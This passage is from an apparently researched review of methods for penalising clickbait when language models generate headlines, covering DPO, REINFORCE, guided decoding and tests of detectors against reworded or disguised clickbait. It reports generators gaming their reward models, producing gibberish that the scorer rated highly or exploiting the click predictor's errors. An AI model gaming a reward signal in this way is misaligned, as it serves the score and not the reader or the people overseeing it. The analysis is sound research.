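Everyone in these tests was already on Upworthy's site, which was known for clickbait, and Aubin Le Quéré and Matias cannot rule out that its readers had an unusual taste for vague headlines. The stories were mostly about everyday life and entertainment. Readers of political or financial news may want the main fact first, and reading habits may have changed since 2015.

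By contrast, *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) found that readers of nine local newspaper websites favoured summary headlines over curiosity headlines. At such a site, training on clicks alone might already push a generator towards A, in which case the click reward would do little to counteract a light penalty. The Engaging News Project, which studied readers' reactions instead of their clicks, found that question headlines made people more negative about the headline and the story they expected, while forward references made no difference.

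Gligorić and colleagues compare their results with headline tests that other publishers ran through Chartbeat, an analytics service. The results match on emotional words and on how hard it is to predict a winner from wording, but not on length. *Reading dies in complexity* reports that simpler headlines won more clicks at both the Washington Post and Upworthy, and in a follow-up survey the odds of choosing a headline were 2.83 times as high for the simple version. But Gligorić and colleagues found no significant effect of readability at Upworthy, and in the 2021 draft longer and harder-to-read headlines did better. The direction of an effect can depend on how researchers measure the feature, even on one site.

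The result for questions also has exceptions. INFORMS's *Q&A-Style Messaging Can Increase Public Health Engagement and Information Seeking, Study Finds* (2025) describes field experiments in the United States and Ghana in which health messages in question-and-answer form increased engagement compared with direct statements. A health publisher that took its weights from Upworthy could therefore wrongly assume that penalising questions would not reduce engagement. It would do better to test the effect on its own readers.

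## Experiments that train generators with a clickbait score

The most direct test of a clickbait penalty would be to train two headline generators, one with the penalty and one without, and compare what their headlines leave out. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. A student project at Stanford and a study of Upworthy's headline tests come closest. An older experiment did the reverse by training a generator to get the highest possible clickbait score.

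### A score to maximise

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, wanted to make Chinese news headlines more sensational. They first built a small neural network that scores how sensational a headline is from 0 to 1. They had no human labels, so for sensational examples they used about 170,000 Tencent News headlines that had drawn many comments. For plain examples they used headlines written by a summarisation model, which tends to keep an article's meaning but lose its appeal. One original headline began "One trip to earn 100 thousand?" before reporting that China Railway had opened lines for two courier firms. The summariser wrote only that the railway was opening two express lines.

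The scorer matched the majority of 11 annotators on 65 of 100 test headlines, where guessing would match about half. A second version, which used little-discussed headlines as the plain examples, matched the majority on 60 percent.

Xu and colleagues then trained a headline generator by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. Maximising the score led to unnatural text, such as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction" (in translation), which the scorer rated 0.99996. The scorer had been trained to distinguish popular headlines from summaries, not to detect gibberish. A generator that produces many texts will eventually produce some that the scorer overrates.

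Their solution was to make the generator imitate human headlines as well, in a proportion that depends on the headline:

loss = (1 − s) × reinforcement loss + s × imitation loss

Here s is the scorer's rating of the human headline for the training article. The generator mostly learns to copy the style of a headline that scores 0.9, but when the headline scores 0.2, four-fifths of the weight goes to reinforcement learning, which pushes the generator toward something more sensational. Most human headlines in the training data scored low, so reinforcement learning got 76 percent of the weight on average. This still produced some unnatural phrases, so the researchers removed training headlines that scored below 0.1.

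Ten annotators judged the headlines for 50 articles:

| Source of the headlines | Judged sensational | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation model | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation, equal weights | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation, variable weights | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| Human authors | 57.8% | 80.6% |

So a scorer that was wrong about a third of the time still changed the generator considerably. Consistent errors add up over many training steps instead of partly cancelling out as random ones do.

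Some of the printed headlines withhold information, though the annotators didn't judge them on this. For one article, the summariser wrote that smart watches would start to have smartphone features. The generator with variable weights wrote "What you should know about smart watches!", which leaves out the news. For an article about black spots in photos from a Nikon camera, the generator with equal weights replaced the spots with "something strange", while the one with variable weights kept the spots and added "In Serious Trouble!" For an article about a Beijing investment fund, the generator with variable weights included the sum involved, 50 billion, which the summariser had left out.

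The same score thus rewarded withholding, exaggeration and useful detail. If a publisher subtracted it as a penalty, training would discourage all three. The penalty would at least push the generator toward a reasonable target, since the scorer's plain examples are summaries, like headline A. Webis raters, by contrast, also gave low scores to some headlines that withhold their news.

### A detector penalty on a T5 model

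In the Stanford project *DeClickbaiting the News*, Elabd, Malde and Karanam wanted a model that would read an article and its headline and write a new headline that kept the author's intent and avoided clickbait. They fine-tuned T5, a language model that converts one text into another, on the non-clickbait items in the 2017 Webis corpus. They also fine-tuned BERT as a clickbait detector on the same corpus and added its score to T5's training loss.

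The detector correctly classified 85.3 percent of its test items. This is a modest result, since labelling everything "not clickbait" would be correct about 76 percent of the time on this corpus. The input format may have lowered its accuracy. The students put the headline after the article, and BERT accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If they cut off the end of long inputs, as is usual, the detector never received the headlines of long articles.

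They compared four versions of T5: one with no extra term, one with a term for closeness to a summary of the article, one with the clickbait penalty, and one with both. They used three kinds of measure:

- BLEU, comparing the new headline with the original one.
- ROUGE, for the words and phrases that the new headline shares with the article.
- Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original headlines, calculated with two different embedding models.

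The version with only the penalty did best on BLEU, ROUGE and one of the two cosine similarities. The version with both terms did worse on ROUGE and cosine similarity than the versions with either term alone.

None of these measures shows whether the headlines became less like clickbait. When the original headline is clickbait, BLEU and cosine similarity even tend to give higher scores to generated headlines that keep the clickbait. The students had a detector but reported no clickbait scores for the generated headlines.

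A few of the generated headlines printed in the paper omit important facts in a sober tone. "Boat Race: unexploded bomb found near starting line" became a sentence about police being called to a wartime bomb near Putney, with no mention of the race, although the article was mostly about the race. For an article on unemployment in France, the version trained with the summary term generated a headline about a 0.9 percent fall in the number of people looking for work, without naming the country. Neither headline is written to tease, so both would probably get a low clickbait score, even though they give the reader less information than they should.

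### Why the penalty may have had no effect

The students give their penalty as −p × k, where p is the detector's probability that the generated headline is clickbait and k is a constant. Training minimises the loss, and this term falls as p rises. With k = 2, a headline with p = 0.95 would add −1.9 to the loss and one with p = 0.10 would add −0.2, so the penalty would push the generator towards clickbait. It needs a plus sign or a negative k. The minus sign may be a mistake in the write-up that isn't in the students' code.

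Correcting the sign would not fix a more basic problem. Language models learn by gradient descent, in which the training program computes how a tiny change in each of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. A tiny change in the weights makes a word like "shocking" slightly more or less probable, but the generator usually still picks the same word, so the headline and its clickbait score stay the same. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and adding the score to the loss changes the loss's value but not what the generator learns.

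Reinforcement learning solves this by working with the average score over everything the generator might write. Suppose it writes headlines B and C equally often, and the detector gives them 0.95 and 0.35. The average is 0.65. If a small change in the weights lowers the probability of B from 50 to 49 percent, the average falls by 0.006, although the score of each headline stays the same. The average therefore has a gradient:

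gradient of the average score = average of [c(y) × gradient of log π(y)]

Here c(y) is again the clickbait score of headline y, and π(y) is its probability. The program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling headlines and scoring them, without access to the detector's internals. In practice, it first subtracts a typical score, here 0.65, from each headline's score. B scores 0.30 above this value, so training makes it less probable, while C scores 0.30 below and becomes more probable. Xu and colleagues used this method, called REINFORCE, for their sensationalism reward.

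Another solution is to give the detector an average of word embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities, instead of finished words. The score then changes smoothly with those probabilities. This is awkward with T5 and BERT because the two models split text into different tokens.

Elabd and colleagues describe neither technique. If their detector read finished headlines, the penalty had no effect, and the penalised version did better only because of chance differences between training runs. The project therefore gives little evidence for or against clickbait penalties.

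### A clickbait penalty in DPO

Direct preference optimization offers a third solution, because it learns from headlines that already exist. A publisher can run the detector once on every tested headline and store the scores. The formula for the best penalised generator, rearranged in the way that leads to ordinary DPO, then gives this loss:

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] + λ [ c(w) − c(l) ] )

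The only new part is the last term, the penalty weight times the difference in clickbait score between the winner w and the loser l. When the winner is more clickbaiting, this term makes the loss smaller from the start, so training raises the winner's probability less than it would if the less clickbaiting headline had won.

The invented blood-sugar scores from the theory section illustrate the effect. The table gives the average push on the generator when training starts, counting both the tests A loses and the tests it wins. A positive number means training pushes the generator towards the headline that leaves out the walk.

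| Pair | Clicks only (λ = 0) | With penalty (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | +0.38 | −0.05 |
| C against A | +0.32 | +0.14 |

The penalty is just strong enough to turn the generator away from B, but training still favours C over A. As expected, the result agrees with the theory, since both use the same formula.

This method takes little compute and has no gradient problem, but the detector scores only the headlines that people wrote for the tests. If the generator later develops its own stock phrase, the phrase isn't penalized until someone collects and scores new headlines.

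### How training on headline tests amplifies a word

The most informative experiments on click training use Upworthy's tests. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) proposed fine-tuning a generator together with explanations of why headlines succeed. They extended this work in *From What Works to Why It Works*, for which they used 23,437 tested headlines and collected the full text of the articles from the web.

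Ordinary DPO on this data raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. According to Sudhir's slides from February 2026, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The vocabulary also shrank. The generator overused its five most common words, and words outside the 500 most common practically disappeared.

Readers' preferences alone don't seem to explain such a large change. In the regression by Gligorić and colleagues, negative words added 0.18 to a headline's log-odds of winning a test. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the formula for the best generator would multiply the odds of such a word by exp(0.18/0.1), or about 6. That would take "shocking" from 0.7 to roughly 4 percent. Its odds actually rose by a factor of about 110. "Shocking" may attract more clicks than the average negative word, and the researchers may have used a smaller β. But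 DPO can also overshoot, because it treats each pair as a win or loss, however narrow the margin, and a large model can keep fitting these results long after it has learned the average effect.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows DPO amplifying a phrase that had no effect on readers. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays get more votes than those posted on Fridays, probably because the site is busier early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer in the training data, then trained models to write answers. The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1 percent of its answers. A model trained to imitate the data used it in 13.7 percent, close to the one in seven expected. A DPO model, trained to prefer answers with more votes, used it in 21.2 percent.

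Most of Upworthy's tests were randomized, which protects against this kind of error, but in tests from the faulty period DPO could credit a word for a difference between audiences. Loghmani's remedy, removing the estimated effect of known outside factors from the reward before training, would help with such errors but not with words that really do attract clicks.

### Training with explanations of why headlines work

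Wang, Sudhir and Zhou try to steer the generator away from such words by adding hypotheses about readers to its training. The method has four steps:

1. A language model looks at a small batch of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won.
2. The researchers test each suggestion by how much it improves generated headlines across the whole training set.
3. A search program tries combinations of the successful hypotheses and keeps the best set.
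4. The generator gets this set as text while it is fine-tuned on the headline pairs.

The selected hypotheses concern things like curiosity gaps, a protagonist, and specific details that matter to the audience. The researchers say that β limits how far the generator moves from the reference model and the hypotheses determine where it moves. This plausibly works because training now has two ways to make a winning headline more probable. It can raise the probability of the headline's individual words or make the generator follow the hypotheses more closely. The second way doesn't depend on any particular word, so it should carry over better to new articles.

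Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38 percent of the time and those from ordinary DPO 31.5 percent of the time. The rest were presumably ties. Excluding those, evaluators chose the new method about 55 percent of the time, a clear but modest advantage. The method also reduced clickbait and hyperbole and kept the vocabulary richer, although the training did not target these directly. The advantage was largest with little training data, and Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with only a quarter of the tests.

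The researchers also compared their method with penalising clickbait directly. The penalty did not improve every measure at once, and neither did hypotheses from human experts, a language model's untested knowledge or four existing hypothesis generators. The result is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't explain how they built the penalty or give its scores. The penalty might have removed most of the clickbait but still failed this comparison because the vocabulary stayed narrow.

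That outcome would be unsurprising, because this kind of penalty doesn't reward variety. If the detector recognises "shocking" but not another overused phrase, that phrase becomes more common. Penalties may still reduce clickbait, but the comparison suggests that a clickbait penalty alone doesn't repair all the damage from click training.

The new method's better results don't show whether its headlines withhold information. One of its hypotheses is that curiosity gaps attract readers, and a generator that follows it while avoiding "shocking" could easily write headline C. Following the hypothesis about specific details would have the opposite effect, since naming the walk makes the headline more specific. Evaluators' preferences can't show which hypothesis has more influence, because people may well prefer a headline that makes them curious. The abstract reports no separate measure of withholding.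 Running a spoiler generator on headlines from both methods would provide one, and the researchers have already collected the articles it would need.

### Systems that penalise falsehood

Other headline generators combine a reward for attractiveness with a check on accuracy. *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020), an early example, aimed to write popular headlines that stay true to the article. Designers of these systems often describe the accuracy check as protection against clickbait, but it can detect only one kind, headlines that misrepresent the article.

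In *HonestBait*, Chen, Wu and Ku (2023) rewarded forward references to help fact-checks compete with fake news. In a preliminary study, Chinese readers found the fake headline more interesting than the fact-checked one in 39.8 percent of pairs, and the fact-checked one more interesting in 23.6 percent. About 73 percent of the preferred Chinese headlines contained a forward reference, compared with 22 percent of the rejected ones.

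HonestBait uses one classifier to recognise the kinds of forward reference in a headline, and another to predict which kinds the fake version of a story would use. The generator earns rewards for matching the prediction, for sensational wording, and for staying consistent with the article. According to the paper, the headlines were 11.25 percent more attractive than the human-written fact-check headlines and remained highly accurate. The reward thus discourages false claims but encourages withholding information, so Headline C would score well.

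Chen and colleagues trained one version of the Baidu system described in the section on theory with an accuracy check and one without, and compared both with a model that had only imitated successful headlines. They used a separate language model to estimate how well each article supported its headline.

| Baidu model | Predicted click score | Support from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.16 | 75.7 |
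| Click training with accuracy check | 11.38 | 80.2 |
| Click training without accuracy check | 12.79 | 47.3 |

The check reduced the gain in predicted clicks by about two-fifths and prevented a collapse in accuracy. The researchers describe the headlines generated without it as clickbait or hallucinations that exploit the click predictor's errors. This is good evidence that an added penalty can control exaggeration and invention. It has little bearing on withholding, because a headline can leave out the main fact and still be fully supported by the article.

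Chen and colleagues also argue that their final headlines aren't clickbait because, in a live test, click-through rate rose by 2.57 percent and the time users spent reading rose by 0.87 percent. But if the second figure is each user's total reading time, the average visit became slightly shorter, because reading time rose less than clicks did. That would be compatible with a little more clickbait.

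An accuracy check made less difference in *Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a generator of ad headlines for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. It used the average of five rewards, for predicted clicks, quality, variety, the number of headlines and correct formatting. The score for how well the ad's content supported the headlines fell only from 76.7 to 75.1 when the quality reward was removed. Predicted clicks made up only a fifth of the total reward, which probably gave the generator less incentive to invent things. Part of the variety reward depended on how many of 16 styles the headlines covered. Those styles included questions and exaggeration, so the generator could earn some reward by exaggerating, as long as it also wrote other kinds of headline.

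### Keeping click training away from the generator

The Chinese video company Kuaishou decided against this kind of click training for the system that writes its phone notifications recommending videos. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company explored DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods but did not adopt them. Clicks on notifications depend heavily on names of pop idols and on specific numbers, so training on clicks can teach a generator to add these even when they don't fit the video. The resulting notifications can contradict the facts, which the company considered unacceptable.

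This shortcut differs from the one at Upworthy, where replacing a name with "he" or "she" tended to increase clicks. Training for clicks would have rewarded Kuaishou's generator for adding too many details, including false ones. A clickbait detector that looks for vague wording would probably miss a false name, and so would a spoiler penalty, because the text wouldn't seem to leave anything out. Which penalty a click-trained generator needs therefore depends on what its audience clicks on.

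Kuaishou instead trained its 8-billion-parameter generator to imitate more than 70,000 successful notifications in chosen styles, such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. The generator writes several candidates for each video, and a small BERT model trained on live tests picks the one likely to get the most clicks. The BERT model identified the winner in 73.6 percent of test pairs. Because it only chooses among finished candidates, it can't teach the generator new ways to attract clicks, but it can still favour the most clickbaiting candidate. Click-through rate rose by 14 percent on the notifications that the system replaced.

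After fine-tuning, suspense notifications rose from 6 to 11.8 percent of all those selected, mostly because the new generator supplied more of the notifications. The share of videos for which a new text beat the existing one rose from 44 to 83 percent. Suspense therefore made up about 14 percent of the winning new texts both before and after fine-tuning, while practical notifications rose from 4 to 11 percent of those texts.

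Kuaishou also guarded against clickbait without a detector, by filtering the generator's training examples. It kept only notifications where fewer than 40 percent of views were short, more than half were long, and fewer than 1 percent led to negative feedback. The generator was therefore unlikely to learn from notifications that attracted many clicks but disappointed most viewers. The model that picks the final text lacks this protection because it was trained only on which notification got the higher click-through rate.

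## An experiment that penalises clickbait while the headline is being written

The penalties in the last section were meant to change what a generator learns. A penalty can instead influence each word as the generator writes, without changing the generator itself. Aperstein and colleagues tried this in 2026. Their paper is the closest published work to the missing comparison because it includes headlines written with and without a clickbait penalty, but it includes only five pairs.

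### Steering a model one word at a time

A language model writes by decoding. It gives every possible next word a probability, a program picks one, and the step repeats with the longer text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steer these choices with a second, smaller model. Their rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If a is a desired attribute of the finished text, such as formality, then

P(next word | text so far, a) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(a | text so far + next word)

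The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The first factor on the right comes from the language model. The second comes from a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut labelled texts off at different points and give each fragment the label of the whole text. To save time, they run the classifier on only the 200 most likely next words.

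Because the method predicts the finished text, it can choose earlier words to suit a later one. In one test, the model had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymed, scanned and ended a sentence. To rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would fall on the tenth syllable. The steered model met all three conditions in 44 percent of couplets, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and none for the unsteered model. With a perfect classifier, the method would produce only texts with the attribute, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the attribute isn't guaranteed.

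Dusan (2022) had already paired this method with a clickbait classifier in *clickbaitonator*, an online demo. A slider makes the headlines more or less like clickbait, but Dusan published no evaluation with the demo.

### A bonus for engagement and a penalty for clickbait

Aperstein and colleagues use two guide models, both fine-tuned from BERT. One gives a clickbait score, S_cb. The other scores ten engagement tactics, such as curiosity gaps and provocative questions, and the user chooses which to encourage. If x is the headline so far and y a possible next word, the rule is

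log p(y | x) = log p_LLM(y | x) + λ_pos × S_pos(x + y) − λ_neg × S_cb(x + y) + constant

Here p_LLM is the base model's probability, and S_pos is the sum of the encouraged tactics' scores minus the scores of any discouraged ones. The two weights, λ_pos and λ_neg, can change from one headline to the next without retraining.

Aperstein and colleagues subtract the clickbait score itself, which is a milder penalty than Yang and Klein's rule, which would add the logarithm of the probability that the headline is not clickbait. Suppose a headline begins "The White House budget chief" and the base model can continue with either of two verbs. The probabilities and scores below are invented, the penalty weight is 1, and there is no engagement bonus.

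| Next word | Base model | Clickbait score | Aperstein and colleagues' rule | Yang and Klein's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reveals" | 60% | 0.90 | 43% | 16% |
| "expects" | 40% | 0.20 | 57% | 84% |

The penalty weight would have to be about 3 to match the stronger rule. The penalty works only through differences in score between candidate words, so it also loses its effect once a headline is clearly clickbait. After "You won't believe", almost any next word would leave the score close to 1. The opening words therefore matter most, but the clickbait scorer is probably least reliable there. Aperstein and colleagues gave short fragments less weight in training because such fragments contain little evidence.

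*NewsReWrite*, ApartsinProjects' description of the project's code, names the base model as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gives another version of the rule, which uses the base model's probability instead of its logarithm. This would give the guides much more influence. "Reveals" would score 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, while a word with a probability of only 1 percent and a clickbait score of 0.05 would score higher, at 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. It is unclear which version produced the printed headlines.

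### Clickbait and "clickability"

The researchers don't want to remove all engagement tactics. They argue that clickbait differs only in degree from "clickability", their word for legitimate appeal. Their list describes an acceptable and an excessive form of each tactic. For example, emphasis is acceptable when it matches an event's real importance and becomes exaggeration when it goes beyond that.

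The distinction is harder to apply to withholding. In the list, a curiosity gap withholds essential facts to force a click, while its acceptable counterpart discloses part of the story and keeps the "core factual claim". Headline C, "The evening habit that researchers say lowers blood sugar", could fit either description, depending on whether the core claim is that some habit lowers blood sugar or that walking does. Temporary vagueness is also acceptable under the list if the article resolves it without misleading anyone. C meets that standard, although readers who don't click never learn what the habit is.

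### What the guides learned from

Both guides learned from neutral headlines and clickbait versions of them, with no examples of the acceptable forms in between. The neutral headlines come from Reuters, through the ISOT Fake News Dataset, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a clickbait version of each using one to three named tactics.

One of the printed training examples starts from a report that the White House budget chief "expects delay in hitting debt limit". GPT-4o-mini was prompted to create a curiosity gap by withholding essential details, without adding new facts. It wrote that the budget chief "reveals shocking delay in debt limit". This withholds very little, since the reader still learns who spoke and that there is a delay. The rewrite mainly adds the word "shocking", which hardly fits, because a delay in hitting the limit gives the government more time before it runs out of room to borrow.

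Some labels don't match their headlines. The example for "lists or superlatives" is "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither. It does leave out information from the original, which named Ukraine and Turkey and indicated that no country would take the stowaways. But it also has a stock phrase, as do the other three printed clickbait headlines. A model could learn to recognise all four from phrases like "shocking" and "You won't believe" without learning anything about missing facts.

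As in FUDGE, the guides learned from fragments as well as whole headlines. The two debt-limit headlines share their first five words, so identical fragments have opposite labels until "expects" or "reveals" appears. From this pair, the scorer can learn only that "reveals" and the words after it signal clickbait.

The clickbait scorer had an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic headlines it wasn't trained on. AUROC is the chance that the scorer rates a random clickbait headline above a random neutral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Aperstein and colleagues say they expected such a result from a controlled synthetic dataset. Reuters journalists wrote every neutral headline and GPT-4o-mini wrote every clickbait one, so a scorer could do this well by distinguishing GPT-4o-mini's writing from the journalists'. The paper reports no test on clickbait written by people, and detectors trained on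 human labels score much lower on such clickbait.

The same doubt applies to the group's earlier detector, which Nofar and colleagues trained and tested on GPT-4o's rewrites. GPT-4o itself classified only about half of these rewrites as clickbait, so many may not have been obvious clickbait.

Training both guides on the same data also sets them against each other. Every headline that taught the engagement model about curiosity gaps was labelled clickbait, so the bonus and the penalty respond to much the same text. The penalised rewrites use λ_pos = 0.5 and λ_neg = 1. If both guides worked perfectly, clickbait using one requested tactic would gain 0.5 and lose 1, leaving a net penalty of 0.5. With two requested tactics, it would gain 1 and lose 1, so the penalty would disappear. (In the version of the rule that ApartsinProjects gives, the bonus is an average over the tactics, so a net penalty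 of 0.5 would remain.)

### Five headlines with and without the penalty

Aperstein and colleagues conclude from their five pairs that the penalised headlines are more restrained and informative. That is partly true of some pairs, but several penalised headlines are more teasing or less informative than their counterparts.

The original headline reported that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record and that Dortmund had lost. Without the penalty, the model generated a question about what was behind Kane's "remarkable milestone" and mentioned Dortmund's defeat. With the penalty, it generated "Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?" This version omits both the record and the defeat, and "unstoppable" is at least as strong as "remarkable".

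In the unpenalised headline for a story about gambling in Venezuela, the country's desperate situation "Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets". The penalised headline drops the high stakes, which the original didn't mention, but it keeps "desperate" and changes the frenzy to a "Frenzied Quest for Luck". Readers might no longer realise that the story is about gambling.

In the original headline, Arctic drilling had hit "speed bumps" in a US tax bill. The penalty shortened the generated headline from "Frozen ambitions stall in the unexpectedly icy waters of fiscal legislation" to "Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze". This is the clearest case of restraint, but neither generated headline mentions drilling, so both withhold the article's subject.

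For a story about Apple and encryption, the headline generated without the penalty raises a question and gives the answer: "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy." The penalised version opens with "Behind Closed Doors" and replaces encryption policy with "Encryption Secrets". This suggests something hidden that is not in the original, which is about a rift within the government.

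The original Lockheed Martin headline reported a $450 million Pentagon contract. The unpenalised headline asks what is behind the "investment" and gives the sum. The penalised one states more plainly that the company has won a deal, then adds "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" It omits the $450 million figure, which would largely answer that question. A spoiler generator with access to the article could supply the figure, so a spoiler penalty would probably penalise this headline more than the unpenalised one.

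Some of the teasing is deliberate, because the engagement bonus was set to favour a curiosity gap in the Kane, Apple and Lockheed headlines, and a provocative question in the Lockheed one as well. These examples can't show how the penalty would affect a generator without such instructions. For the Apple and Lockheed headlines, the only ones with two requested tactics, the published rule could also cancel the penalty completely.

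The clickbait scorer may also have had little chance to learn that questions can be clickbait. According to ApartsinProjects, the prompt for the synthetic clickbait prohibited question marks, and none of the four printed examples has one. Two of the five penalised rewrites end in a question mark, the same number as without the penalty.

The paper reports no human ratings, clicks or automatic scores for the rewrites, including clickbait scores. It refers to "measurable gains in engagement salience" but gives no measurements, and leaves human judgements and real engagement data to future work. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because the paper gives only one headline per setting and doesn't explain how the researchers chose the examples. The five pairs show that a headline written under a clickbait penalty can withhold more information than one written without it, but not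 how often this happens.

### Choosing among finished drafts

A simpler method is to have the generator write several complete headlines and then choose among them. The detector can score whole headlines, and an editor can see which ones it rejected. No published test appears to use a clickbait detector to filter or rank headline drafts, but the invented scores from the theory section show why the choice of score matters. Suppose the drafts for the blood-sugar article include the summary A, the loud headline B and the sober headline C.

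| How the program chooses | Headline chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest click score | B |
| Lowest clickbait score | A |
| Highest click score among drafts with a clickbait score below 0.5 | C |
| Click score minus 3 × clickbait score | C |
| The same, minus 3 × spoiler score | A |

Both methods that balance clicks against the clickbait score choose C every time, but the trained generator with the same penalty wrote it 57 percent of the time. If the generator rarely writes a headline like A, there may be nothing better to select, even with a good spoiler score.

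Existing systems mostly choose drafts for their appeal. *Assessing and Enhancing the Quality of News Headlines Using Machine Learning* (Omidvar, 2025) selects the draft with the highest predicted popularity from a set of ten. In *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a model trained on clicks chooses subject lines for emails from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. For each email, it chooses between a line from ChatGPT and the first few words of the user's post. This raised visits to the site by 1 percent, whereas sending ChatGPT's lines without this check reduced visits by 2.8 percent, even when the prompt told ChatGPT to extract the line from the post.

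Zeng and colleagues describe the click model as a guard against misleading lines that look like clickbait, but it learned only which line got more clicks, so it would reject clickbait only where readers avoid it. One of their comparisons suggests that readers don't always avoid it. "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got only 56 percent of the click rate of a line that began "There is a petition in Papillion" and broke off before the petition's purpose. The researchers blame the first line's resemblance to an advertisement, but the accidental curiosity gap in the second may also have helped. In other cases the more informative line got more clicks, as when a line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car beat the greeting "Good morning neighbors."

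Selection can affect clicks more than training does. At Baidu, Chen and colleagues found that a generator trained only to imitate successful headlines lowered click-through rate by 1.5 percent compared with the original titles. Choosing among its drafts according to live clicks turned this into a gain of 1.37 percent. Training the generator with rewards increased the gain to 2.28 percent, and a selector that also used profiles of readers' interests, education and estimated spending brought it to the 2.57 percent mentioned earlier. The researchers note that this selector can identify groups who prefer curiosity-driven titles to informative ones. It could then send headlines like C mainly to the readers most likely to click on them, even if the generator wrote no more of them than before.

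## Tests of detectors on reworded, disguised and machine-written clickbait

Researchers can test whether a clickbait penalty can be evaded without training a generator. They take headlines that a detector classifies as clickbait, reword them so that each still leaves out the same fact, and score them again. If the scores drop sharply, a penalty based on that detector could push a generator from loud headlines like B to sober ones like C.

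### Rewording

Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*. They had language models rewrite clickbait from the 2017 Webis corpus in six styles, then ran a RoBERTa-based detector and a BERT-based detector on the originals and the rewrites. The table gives the share that each detector still flagged as clickbait.

| Version | RoBERTa | BERT |
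|---|---|---|
| Original | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Casual | 80.3% | 98.6% |
| Humorous | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| Clickbait | 73.7% | 97.7% |
| Neutral | 63.6% | 89.3% |
| Inspirational | 56.8% | 96.3% |
| Formal | 46.8% | 85.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives misclassification rates of 2.58 to 30.63 percent, which don't match this table, where they run from about 1 to 53 percent.)

The "clickbait" row is a useful control because those rewrites were supposed to stay clickbait. RoBERTa missed about a quarter of them, so unfamiliar phrasing alone seems to have lowered its detection rate. The formal tone lowered it by another 27 percentage points. The corresponding drops for BERT were 2 and 12 points.

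BERT may be less robust than it looks. The test set contained only clickbait, so a detector that flagged every headline would have scored 100 percent on every row. BERT's results on the original headlines are suspiciously close to perfect, given that the best F1 on this corpus's official test set is about 0.74. Without ordinary headlines in the test, there is no way to tell how much of BERT's success comes from recognizing clickbait rather than flagging headlines indiscriminately.

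The detection rates also don't show whether each rewrite still withholds what the original withheld. The rewriting models probably couldn't supply the missing fact, because Hasan and colleagues paired each headline with a similar Reddit post instead of its own article. But a rewrite can omit the fact without making readers curious about it. "Study examines blood sugar" leaves out the walk, as B does, but hardly makes anyone wonder about a habit, so a detector would be right to give it a lower score.

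Their own measure of the curiosity gap can't settle this, because it rates only emotion:

curiosity gap = arousal × (1 − dominance) + valence

Arousal is how stirring the text is, dominance is how much in control it makes the reader feel, and valence is how pleasant it is. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A cheerful headline that tells the whole story, with invented values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, would score 1.05. Headline C, with values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, would score 0.65.

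Rewording tests in other fields have gone wrong by changing what the text means. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four methods that fool text classifiers by swapping words. Between 96 and 99 percent of the alterations they analysed changed the meaning, so a change in the classifier's answer was often justified. A clickbait test needs a stricter check than theirs, in which someone confirms that the reworded headline raises the same question and still doesn't answer it.

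Smaller edits barely affect some detectors. *ClickGuard*, which combines BERT with counts of features such as pronouns and punctuation, changed its score by an average of 0.066 when its developers replaced words with synonyms, 0.068 when they added typos, 0.071 when they deleted random words and 0.079 when they shuffled the word order. The scores of versions that used only the counts changed by 0.42 to 0.48, although the counts alone had classified 88 percent of unedited headlines correctly.

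Part of the full model's stability is worrying, although the developers treat it as a strength. Shuffling destroys a sentence, so a score that hardly changes must depend mostly on which words are present. Deletion can also turn a complete headline into one that withholds information, so a good measure of withholding should change a lot when someone cuts "20-minute walk" from headline A. None of these edits resembles the move from B to C, which replaces most of the headline.

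### Clickbait disguised by people

Human authors also disguise clickbait. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Clickbait Detection by De-confounding Biases Using Causal Representation Inference*, studied posts whose creators add respectable text or pictures to get past a platform's detector. An ordinary detector learns that such material usually accompanies honest posts, so it gives posts containing it a lower clickbait score. The phrase "researchers say" could lower headline C's score in the same way.

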